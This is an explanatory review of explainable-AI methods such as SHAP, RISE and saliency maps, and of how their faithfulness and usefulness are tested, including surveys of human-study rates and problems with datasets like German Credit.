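# Explanation methods for AI: safety-critical claims and the datasets used to test them

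## What explanation methods are for and how they are tested

An explanation method is a procedure that produces an account of why an AI model gave a particular output. Researchers call the field explainable AI (XAI) or interpretability. Engineers make most modern models, including neural networks, with a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit the data, instead of writing the rules by hand. Explanation methods are needed because a doctor who reads the output "pneumonia" cannot tell from those numbers what in the X-ray led to it. Such a model is usually called a black box. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behavior in terms a human can understand.

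Many systems need no explanation, such as a machine that sorts letters by postal code, because its errors do little harm and long use has shown that it works. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued that explanations are needed when people cannot fully specify what they want from a system. For example, engineers cannot list every scene in which a self-driving car might fail, and a bank cannot put its whole idea of fairness into a formula. An explanation gives people something to check when no complete test exists. In practice, motives are more mixed. For *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in their data, twenty wanted to increase trust, eighteen wanted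 to debug a model, and three mentioned regulation.

### Kinds of explanation method

Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a popular version. In principle, SHAP removes features in every possible order, records how much the output changes as each one is removed, and averages the changes for each feature. Suppose an alarm score is 1 only when two features are both present. Removing either feature first drops the score from 1 to 0, and removing the other afterwards changes nothing, so each feature gets one half. LIME, an older method, makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, using the weights as the explanation.

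A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, shown as a heatmap over the pixels. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) produces one by hiding random parts of the image thousands of times and recording the model's confidence each time. Pixels that tended to be visible when confidence was high appear bright. The paper tests this on a photograph of sheep in which a network had also detected a cow, and the bright area for "cow" fell on the one black sheep. Grad-CAM, another common method, needs access to the network's internals because it combines the activity of a late layer with the output's sensitivity to that activity.

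Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have changed the decision. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it if they earned £45,000. Wachter and colleagues wanted these explanations to help the applicant understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. Ideally the change is as small as possible, although they noted that describing several different changes may help an applicant more than describing only the smallest.

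Concept-based methods describe a model's behavior using concepts that people can name, such as "striped" or "neurological disorder", by finding patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to them. One example is the sparse autoencoder, which many researchers now use on language models. It is a second network that learns to represent the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. People then try to label the features. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed definition of a concept.

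These are usually post-hoc explanations, computed after training for a model that wasn't built to be readable. The alternative is a model whose rules a person can follow directly, such as a short list of if-then rules or a scorecard with a handful of points. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that health care and criminal justice should use readable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. But nobody yet knows how to build a readable large language model, so post-hoc methods are often the only option for those systems. Claims that a model is readable also need checking. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of attention, a mechanism by which language networks weight some words more than others. Researchers had treated the weights as a built-in explanation until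 later experiments cast doubt on whether they reflect how the network reaches its output.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

An explanation can be good in three separate ways. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes, plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person, and usefulness is how much it improves that person's results on their task. Measuring one of these and reporting it as another causes many problems.

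Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. An explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model may be the worst case, because it gives the judge a false reason for confidence. They conclude that human ratings cannot measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because anyone who knew the model well enough to rate this would not have needed the explanation.

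Comparing an explanation with what a person would have pointed to has the same problem. Suppose a network recognizes a car partly from the road beneath it. A heatmap that highlights the road is correct, but it scores lower when compared with a box someone drew around the car. A strange-looking explanation may come from a bad explanation method or from an accurate account of a bad model, and inspecting the explanation can't show which. The gap between a convincing explanation and an accurate one can be wide for language models, since they write fluent reasons on request. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that such text can persuade readers while missing the computations that influenced the output, and treats measuring faithfulness as an unsolved problem.

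Usefulness is distinct from both. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. A perfectly faithful counterfactual can still be useless, for example if it advises a loan applicant to be younger. A heatmap on a mammogram can correctly mark a lesion that the radiologist had already found, without helping her diagnose it or decide what to do next.

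Faithfulness is still necessary for most serious purposes, though it isn't enough on its own. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) mentions a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer looking for the cause of an error. An unfaithful explanation misleads both of them.

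### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of testing an explanation into three levels, according to how much of the real use each one keeps.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. A computer calculates a score, such as the number of rules in the explanation or the deletion score described below. The score is a proxy metric, meaning that it stands in for the benefit to a user. This kind of evaluation is inexpensive and easy to repeat. "Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" describes it as most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the type of explanation works. The paper also allows it for immature methods and when experiments on people would be unethical.

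Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and simplified tasks. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from the input and the explanation (forward simulation). Human-grounded evaluation suits general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people can understand under time pressure.

In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task or a shortened version of it. For example, doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanation, and the experimenter compares the results. This is slow and expensive, and it takes up busy people's time, but it is the only level of evaluation that directly measures whether the explanation helps experts do the task better.

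Any of the levels can be appropriate. Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule was that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation." A paper that claims to produce shorter rule lists can test this by counting rules, but one that claims to help doctors should run its tests with doctors, or at least with people doing a task close to a doctor's.

Researchers disagree about how well automatic scores and simplified user tasks can substitute for tests on real tasks. Nauta and colleagues collect arguments for automatic scores. Some are practical, since studies on crowd-work platforms are hard to replicate and often pay participants badly. A more serious argument is that people prefer simple explanations close to what they expected, so user studies may underrate the methods that describe the network best. On the other side, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design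 for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which success at forward simulation did not predict success at a real task, and several in which people's opinions of explanations did not track how well they performed with them. These arguments conflict less than they seem to. People's preference for simple, expected explanations is a good reason to keep human opinion out of tests of faithfulness, and the experimental results are a good reason to infer usefulness only from performance on the task.

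### The deletion test, worked through

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the deletion test, one of the best-known automatic scores, in the same paper as RISE. The tester blacks out pixels in steps, starting with those the saliency map ranks highest, and records the model's probability for the original class after each step until the whole image is black. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. If the map ranks the most important pixels highest, the probability falls early and the area is small. On ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled photographs, RISE scored 0.108 with one standard network, compared with 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM.

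Suppose a risk score is 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c and all three inputs are 1, so the score is 1.0. Removing an input sets it to a baseline value, here 0. For a weighted sum like this, an input's SHAP attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the baseline, so the attributions are 0.6 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.1 for c.

| Inputs removed | Score, largest attribution first (a, b, c) | Score, smallest first (c, b, a) |
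|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Two | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With straight lines between the points, the area for the first order is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0) / 3, or 0.33, compared with an average of 0.5 for a random order. The attribution passes, and no other order could do better. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) showed that ranking inputs by SHAP-style values gives the best possible result for any model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs. When inputs interact, that ranking may not be the best.

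Even as a measure of faithfulness, the deletion test is limited because it uses only the ranking of the inputs. An attribution of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 also scores 0.33, although it badly overstates the first input. An attribution of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 gets the first input exactly right but swaps the other two, and it scores worse, at 0.40. The order reverses if we instead remove one input at a time and measure how far each attribution misses the actual change in the score. The average squared error is then 0.050 for the overstated attribution and 0.027 for the swapped one. Shanklin and colleagues proved that such reversals can occur between several common tests of faithfulness. They trace the reversals to the tests' different assumptions about what an explanation is supposed to tell people, so someone has to choose a test that suits the use.

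The baseline, the value used to represent an absent input, also matters. Zero may be a reasonable choice for some inputs, but no living patient has a blood sugar reading of zero. Blacked-out photographs are unlike anything the model saw in training, so its response to them may reveal little about how it responds to ordinary photographs.

In a medical version of this example, the score is a risk of pneumonia, *a* means that a portable scanner took the X-ray, *b* that the patient has a fever, and *c* that there is a shadow on the lung. Hospital staff use portable scanners for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so the scanner can predict illness without being evidence of pneumonia. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. This model is bad because it relies mostly on the scanner. The attribution still scores 0.33 on the deletion test, as it should, because it is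 still faithful to the model. An explanation that ranked the shadow first and the scanner last would look far more sensible to a doctor but would get the worst possible score, 0.67.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows that the danger is realistic. The study used chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Among portable scans, 41.1% from the inpatient wards showed pneumonia, against 32.8% from the emergency department. A network trained to tell the two departments apart made no errors on 6,254 test images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images carried distinctive text, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. They warned that a pneumonia model could learn to raise its estimate whenever it detected a portable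 scanner.

The choice of baseline could hide the problem. About 80% of the Mount Sinai X-rays with a label for scanner type were portable. If the baseline is the hospital average instead of zero, the scanner's attribution in the example drops from 0.6 to 0.6 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.12. If a fifth of the patients have a fever, fever gets 0.24 and moves to the top of the list, even though the model hasn't changed.

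But if the doctor is shown the scanner at the top, with 0.6 beside it, she might recognize the shortcut and discount the risk score. She might also take the number as a sign that the system is thorough and trust it more, or be too busy to read it. The deletion score is 0.33 in every case, so it can't measure the explanation's incremental effect on her diagnosis. Measuring that requires showing doctors the risk score with and without the attribution and comparing their diagnoses.

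Petsiuk and colleagues introduced RISE with a reference to medical diagnosis, autonomous driving and criminal justice, where a wrong decision can have serious consequences. They tested it on ImageNet and two other public collections of everyday photographs. These are convenience datasets, which are widely used and easy to obtain but don't come from any of those domains. That is a reasonable place to start for a first paper on a general technique, and one example proves little about a field. The broader questions are how often tests match their stated purpose and, when they don't, whether a better-matched test would have changed the conclusion. It did in at least one case. When Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated a fraud detection experiment under more realistic conditions, the benefit that the earlier study had credited to explanations disappeared.

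## How often papers test what they claim, and on which data

Several teams have measured what share of papers on explanation methods include a test with people. Their results range from 0.7% to 22%, mainly because they counted different kinds of papers and looked for the tests in different places. Researchers have studied the choice of data less, and most of what is known about it comes from close study of a few popular datasets.

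### A search of 18,254 papers

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reported the lowest figure, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of scientific abstracts, and found 18,254 papers from the past decade whose title or abstract mentioned explainable AI or a close variant, such as interpretable machine learning. Only 253 of these also had a phrase like "user evaluation", "human experiment" or "end-user feedback" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of the 253 papers. They set aside 16 as off topic and found some form of human study in 128 of the rest, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

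This is a lower bound, because nobody read the other 18,001 papers. A paper counted as having no human study if its abstract lacked the right phrase. The search required a word such as "human" or "user" just before one of seven terms: experiment, test, trial, evaluation, validation, feedback or interview. It therefore misses abstracts that mention only a "user study", a very common name for this kind of test. It would miss "twelve radiologists read 200 scans with and without heatmaps", which contains neither "human" nor "user". It also misses papers that describe their human study only in the body.

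Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure to only 7%. That is fair, but the figure is quite likely to be several times too low. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) found 82 user studies in health care alone, almost two thirds of the number that Suh and colleagues found for all fields. The two searches used different terms and may overlap only in part, but health care is unlikely to account for two thirds of all such studies. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues kept 1,346 papers after screening abstracts for possible user studies, and 967 of those were not about health care.

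The 18,254 papers all matched search terms for explainable AI, but not all of them claim to offer an explanation that a particular person can use. In some, researchers use explanation methods to make scientific discoveries, which other experts can check directly. Suh and colleagues believe such cases are a small minority, but they did not count them.

These problems don't affect what they found in the papers they read. Of the 237 papers on topic, 109 (46%) didn't test the explanation with people, even though their abstracts used one of the phrases. Some described their method as explainable by design and treated that as enough. Others used data from people to train the model, or compared its explanations with labels that people had written earlier.

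Many of the 128 human studies were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Many studies recruited college students to test tools meant for pilots, doctors or security experts, and some included only two or three experts. Some measured plausibility at best, because they asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable, or had them choose between the new method and an alternative with obvious grammatical errors.

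### Counts at computer science conferences

Moshkovitz and colleagues examined a narrower group of 617 explainability papers published between 2023 and 2025 at three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% reported an experiment on faithfulness, and 11% reported a user study, yet 76% claimed to demonstrate a concrete downstream impact.

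The question about impact gave three examples: debugging a model, improving its performance and identifying spurious correlations. A researcher can show that a model performs better without recruiting anyone, which makes the gap between 76% and 11% less serious. The 76% isn't the share of papers that claimed to help someone like a doctor or a judge. None of the 20 questions covered that, or whether the data came from such a person's work.

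To check the language model's answers, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). The survey contains 12,340 answers, and with so few checked, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 70% to 96%. Only 11% of papers were found to report a user study, so a 12% error rate would be serious if the errors fell mostly on that question. But whether a paper reports a user study is easier to determine than the answers to most of the model's other questions, and the share was similar at all six conferences, between 9% and 11%. A larger concern is that the questions cover only what papers claim, so a paper with a poor test of faithfulness still counts toward the 56%.

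An older, manual review by Nauta and colleagues covered 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers (33%) offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked reasonable, while 58% included a quantitative test and 22% had a user study. Domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, or 16 papers, about 5% of the total.

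The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over those years, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%, so the improvement in testing came mostly from more automatic scores. Many of the papers with a quantitative test measured only one property, often plausibility, meaning how well the explanation agreed with what people already believed. The review is limited because it selected papers by words in their titles and did not consider appendices, where authors sometimes put their user studies. It also ends before large language models became a main subject of the field.

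| Count | Papers | How the papers were chosen | Share with a human test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 | Explainable AI in the title or abstract, any field | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 | Explainability papers at three machine learning conferences, 2023–2025 | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 | New methods at twelve computer science conferences, 2014–2020 | 22% |

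All three figures can be right. For example, if a 2019 conference paper introduced an explanation method and tested it on 30 students, Nauta and colleagues would read the paper, find the test and count it. The Scopus search would include the same paper in the 18,254 if its abstract mentioned explainable AI, but would miss the human test and leave the paper out of the 128 if the abstract used the term "user study".

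The Scopus search also includes a type of paper that is rarer at the big conferences, in which researchers build a model for a practical problem and then add an existing explanation method. Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, reviewed 187 papers that applied a model to a problem, added a post-hoc explanation and called the result explainable or interpretable. Of these, 152 (81%) did not evaluate the explanations at all, even with an automatic score. Of the 49 papers that proposed their own explanation method, 16 evaluated it, compared with 19 of the 138 that relied on existing methods such as SHAP or LIME. The sample includes only open-access papers that referred to SHAP or LIME, and one person read them all, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But it makes sense that a broad search would find less testing than a search for new methods at leading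 conferences.

The difference between 11% and 22% probably reflects the choice of conferences more than a decline over time. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their questions to papers from two other conferences in 2025, they found user studies in 19% of papers from CVPR (computer vision) and 20% from ACL (language processing). Nauta and colleagues had included both conferences in their sample. So roughly 10% to 20% of explainability papers at major conferences include some kind of test with people. The share is probably lower in the wider literature, though nobody knows by how much.

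### How users check explanations

People who use explanation methods in their own projects don't test them much more often. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, four had run a user study, fifteen had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, thirteen had run sanity checks, and twelve had used a quantitative score. Eight had not evaluated correctness, and five of those expected the explanations to be correct because the explanations matched what they already thought. A method that reveals a shortcut would fail that last check, since a shortcut is something the user did not expect.

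The respondents chose their methods mostly for convenience. Eighteen cited easy implementation or good documentation, sixteen cited popularity, and ten cited rigorous research. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

Even so, 26 of the 34 reported that the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately, and only one reported no help. This is some evidence that the methods are useful for exploring data and debugging, which were among the respondents' main goals. The evidence is weak because about 70% of the respondents were academics, people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer, and earlier research has found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

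### Reviews by medical field

Medical imaging researchers already work with relevant data, so their field is a good place to see whether better data leads to better tests. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies from 2022 to 2026. The studies used real dental images, such as panoramic X-rays and photographs of teeth, for tasks including finding decay, planning orthodontic treatment and estimating age for forensic purposes. Grad-CAM was by far the most common explanation method.

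Sixteen of the 61 studies (26.2%) included a reader study, in which clinicians or other readers assess cases or model outputs in a structured way. That is more than at the machine learning conferences, but a study could qualify without comparing diagnoses made with and without the explanation. The 26.2% therefore doesn't show how often studies measured the effect of adding an explanation.

Most of the dental studies (56) checked in some way whether the heatmap fell on a sensible part of the mouth, usually by looking at examples. Only six (9.8%) ran a formal localization test, which compares the heatmap with an area that an expert has marked. The reviewers counted none of the studies as testing faithfulness, partly because their strict definition excluded various other quantitative analyses. One study measured clinicians' trust, and two tested their models on independent data from another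 institution or location.

At the machine learning conferences, 56% of papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed to include a user study, compared with 0% and 26.2% in dental imaging. The definitions differ, so the exact gaps mean little, but the overall pattern is plausible. Machine learning researchers can calculate a deletion score quickly but have no dentists nearby to ask, while dental researchers can show a heatmap to a colleague but may never have heard of a deletion score. Dentists who want to rely on a heatmap need both kinds of test.

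The review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues covers only studies that tested explanations with people, so it can't show how common such tests are. Of its 82 studies, 75 included people with formal medical training, including students and residents, and 56 included people with practical experience in the relevant field. This is much better than the general literature, partly because the review excluded 18 papers whose participants had no relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training who judged breast cancer predictions.

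About half of the purely quantitative studies (21) had 16 participants or fewer. A study that compares the averages of two groups of eight can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations or more, which is very large for an aid to diagnosis. Having each person judge many cases both with and without the explanation helps, but the results still depend on so few people.

The review excluded thirty-nine other papers because they had not evaluated the explanation. A hurried reader can mistake a user study of a system that has an explanation for a user study of the explanation itself. If doctors do better with a model and a heatmap than they did alone, the improvement may come entirely from the model's predictions.

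### What the popular datasets contain

The five datasets below are used throughout machine learning research. The first three contain images, and the other two are tables in which each row describes a person.

| Dataset | Contents | What a real decision would add |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 gray images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels | A reader who can't already see the answer |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 color images of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, 32 × 32 pixels | Fine detail and a cost for mistakes |
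| ImageNet | About 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories | Background information and an expert who must act |
| Adult | Answers by about 45,000 people to a 1994 US survey, labeled by whether they earned over $50,000 | Someone who needs to make the prediction |
| German Credit | 1,000 borrowers from 1973–1975, labeled by whether they paid every installment on time | Rejected applicants and a modern lender |

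Most people can read a handwritten 7 or recognize a truck without help, so an explanation has almost no room to improve their answers. Parts of ImageNet are harder, since it includes more than a hundred dog breeds, but a model that confuses two kinds of terrier harms nobody. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray may also know the patient's age, symptoms and previous scans, and she has to decide what to do next. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, while a digital chest X-ray often has several million, and a lung nodule one centimeter across can cover more pixels than a whole CIFAR-10 picture. A heatmap that correctly locates a truck may be far too coarse to locate the nodule.

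The two tables, Adult and German Credit, seem closer to real decisions because they describe people and money. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) examined both in detail in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, a survey of the data behind more than 500 papers on fairness in machine learning. Adult was the most popular dataset, with 118 uses. COMPAS, a set of criminal records from Florida, came second, and German Credit came third with 35 uses. Papers on explanation methods may use these datasets at somewhat different rates than fairness papers do.

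Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted the Adult dataset from census data and donated it to a public repository in 1996. The original survey was careful, with trained interviewers and a sample designed to represent the US population. But Fabris and colleagues call the prediction task contrived, because using someone's education, job and family situation to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 has little social use. The cutoff is arbitrary, and moving it considerably changes both a model's accuracy and its fairness. It is also hard to say whose work an explanation of such a prediction would help.

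German Credit comes from real lending decisions at a regional bank in southern Germany, but it includes only people who received a loan. A lender has to decide about all applicants, and the data don't show whether those the bank turned away would have repaid. The compilers also included a larger share of bad loans than the bank had, to make the numbers of good and bad loans more equal.

The original description of the columns is also wrong, which is a bigger problem for explanations. It reverses the codes for foreign workers, so that fewer than 5% of the borrowers at this German bank would appear to be German. Fabris and colleagues point out that this error doesn't affect a model's accuracy, because the model uses the codes, not their meaning. But it can mislead people who read an explanation. If an attribution based on the old description shows that being a foreign worker lowered an applicant's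 risk, the applicant was actually not a foreign worker. A user would learn the opposite of what the model computed, even from a perfectly faithful method. Fabris and colleagues therefore list interpretability analyses on the original version as invalid. A corrected version has been available since 2019.

The description also misled researchers about sex. One column combines sex and marital status, and it uses the same code for single men as for women who are married, separated or divorced. Researchers therefore cannot recover the borrowers' sex from it, although they have tried to in many papers.

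### OpenXAI and the high-stakes label

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is a public benchmark for feature attribution methods, with ready-made data, models and scores. The paper opens with doctors and judges who need to know when to rely on a model's prediction, and it describes its seven real-world datasets as coming "from high-stakes domains". Five of them are Adult, German Credit, COMPAS and two other credit datasets. The other two are medical, with 768 records from a diabetes study of Pima people and 3,658 from the Framingham Heart Study. The paper notes that researchers already use these datasets widely to evaluate explanation methods.

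The label is partly justified, because lending, bail and heart disease are serious matters, and one of the credit datasets, HELOC, comes from applications by real homeowners. But the label doesn't describe the test. No lender, judge or doctor takes part in the benchmark, and no score measures whether anyone makes better decisions. Agarwal and colleagues say openly that they measure the reliability of explanations and not how well people understand them. A reader could still easily conclude that a method with a high score is ready for medicine.

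German Credit illustrates the risk. The dataset has 700 good borrowers and 300 bad ones, so a rule that calls everyone good is right about 70% of the time. OpenXAI's two models for it were right 64.0% and 61.5% of the time, partly because training gave extra weight to the rarer outcome. That can be sensible for a lender worried about bad loans. Still, it isn't clear that a bank would want either model, and a faithfulness score doesn't show whether an explanation would help a loan officer. Agarwal and colleagues also compared how faithful the explanations were for men and for women. According to Fabris and colleagues, that comparison can't be made reliably, because the relevant column doesn't separate men from women.

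Fabris and colleagues, writing about fairness research, conclude that sweeping claims about the real world based on experiments with Adult, COMPAS and German Credit "should be met with skepticism". The same argument applies to research on explanations, where the problem with German Credit is worse.

### The missing count

Nobody seems to have counted how many papers justify an explanation method by a high-stakes use and then test it only on convenience datasets. The closest evidence comes from Srinivas (2026), who co-wrote the 617-paper survey. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, he recalls that papers commonly claimed uses in "high-stakes critical applications" but that real demonstrations were rare. When he and his colleagues organized a workshop on applications in 2023, they received few papers about applications. His experience in the field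 gives this impression some weight, but we can't derive a percentage from it.

About 5% of the papers reviewed by Nauta and colleagues included a user study with domain experts. If half of all the papers mentioned medicine, law or another high-stakes use, and all the expert studies were in that half, only about 10% of those papers would have tested their method with experts. If more than half mentioned such a use, the share would be even lower. So among papers that presented new methods at major conferences up to 2020, most of those with a high-stakes motivation very probably included no test with experts in the field they mentioned, unless such motivations were much rarer than they appear to be.

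We can infer much less from the counts about which data papers use. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 46% of papers demonstrated an application in computer vision, but those applications could use ImageNet or mammograms. A paper can also use realistic data without involving any experts, as many of the dental studies did. To find out how often the data match the claims, someone would have to draw a random sample of papers and compare the uses each one gives as its motivation with the datasets in its experiments. Two readers could do this for a few hundred papers.

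### Are convenience datasets good enough?

Researchers have good reasons to use convenience datasets. The most obvious is that changing a few settings can turn one explanation method into thousands of variants, and no hospital could test them all with its doctors. It makes sense to eliminate most of them with automatic tests on public data. This works only if the variants that do well on public data also tend to do well in practice, which researchers have rarely checked. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest testing this by choosing a task, measuring how much each explanation helps people with it, and checking whether the automatic score predicts the result.

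Limited access to better data, especially where records are private, only partly explains why researchers use datasets such as Adult. Fabris and colleagues documented 226 datasets from fairness research, including chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and intensive care records. More than 100 appeared in only one paper. Some of those are not public, but many researchers who use Adult could have found a dataset closer to the decision they wrote about.

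Shared datasets also make results comparable and make it harder to pick data that happen to suit a new method. Computer vision benefited greatly from this. Srinivas notes that researchers agreed that progress on ImageNet meant progress in the field, and he hopes explainability will get a similar benchmark. This is difficult because ImageNet's photographs come with correct labels but not with correct explanations of what a network did. Shared datasets can also spread mistakes, as German Credit did with its column for sex.

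The defense succeeds for basic science. Someone who wants to learn how neural networks represent shapes can study a network trained on ImageNet without consulting a radiologist, and Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt such work from their criticism. The claim should match the evaluation, so the paper is fine as long as it claims to have learned something about that network. If the introduction also promises safer diagnoses, the claim goes beyond the evaluation, though deleting a sentence would often fix this.

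Suh and colleagues argue that researchers often avoid human studies because participants are biased or unrepresentative, yet accept ImageNet and other benchmarks that are also biased and may not match the intended use. This is a good argument against dismissing imperfect human studies, but it doesn't show that benchmarks and human studies are interchangeable, since a large dataset of photographs and a small experiment with doctors help answer different questions.

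The last argument for testing on simple data and simple models is that the correct explanation can be known. If a method gets that explanation wrong, there is little reason to trust it with a hospital's model. A failure is more informative than a success, because a method that handles easy cases may still fail on hard ones. But the test has to check what the method was designed to explain.

OpenXAI shows how a test of explanations can mislead. For its simpler models, which add up weighted inputs and convert the sum into a probability, it treats the weights as the correct explanation. On the HELOC data, a basic method that measures the model's sensitivity to each input scored a perfect 1.000 for agreement with the most important features, because the sensitivities of such a model are proportional to its weights. SHAP scored 0.195, barely above the 0.149 for random numbers. SHAP also takes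 account of how far each input is from its baseline, which is why it ranked fever above the scanner in the pneumonia example once the baseline was the hospital average. The weights show which input affects the model's output most when changed slightly, and SHAP shows what sets this patient apart from the average. A doctor might want either one. The SHAP ranking would count as wrong under OpenXAI's test, so the score of 0.195 is weak evidence that SHAP misdescribes the model.

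## Controlled tests where the right explanation is known

Because nobody can look up the correct explanation of a neural network's output, researchers can instead set up cases where they know part of it in advance. They can randomize a network's learned weights, train it to rely on a marking they added to the images, or write the model themselves as a formula.

### The randomization test

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, the map should change when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

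1. Compute the saliency map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the layer before it, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original, for example by rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

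The simplest method tested was the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. It passed, and so did Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. This method computes the gradient but discards negative values at each layer on the way back to the image, which gives much cleaner pictures. Its maps can't help anyone find a shortcut, because they would look the same whether or not the model used one.

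Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. It averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. After several rounds of scrambling, its maps still showed the outline of a bird, although their positive and negative values were no longer related to the original ones. The outline remained because the multiplication copies it from the photograph into the map, whatever the gradients are.

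In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorized the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. People who judge maps by eye could easily mistake those edges for an explanation.

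### Disputes about the test

A saliency method can fail a sanity check because of the task used to test it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noted that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so the maps of a trained and an untrained network may both correctly highlight it. They made harder images by placing two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of categories. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. The evidence is mainly example images, but a few clear examples are enough to prove that the method's maps sometimes depend on the model. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

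Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a method producing pure noise gets an excellent score on the randomization test, because its maps never resemble each other. A faithful method may do worse, because scrambling starts at the output and leaves the early layers intact at first. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after scrambling. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a pass-or-fail check but not as a way to rank methods. The result can also depend on how the researcher randomizes the weights, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021).

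A faulty explanation method can pass the randomization test, because its output only has to change when the model's weights are randomized. Suppose a method always reports the contributions to the earlier risk score, 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c, in reverse order. With all inputs equal to 1, it would report 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. New random weights would change these values, so the method would pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomization and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but the test can't support that conclusion.

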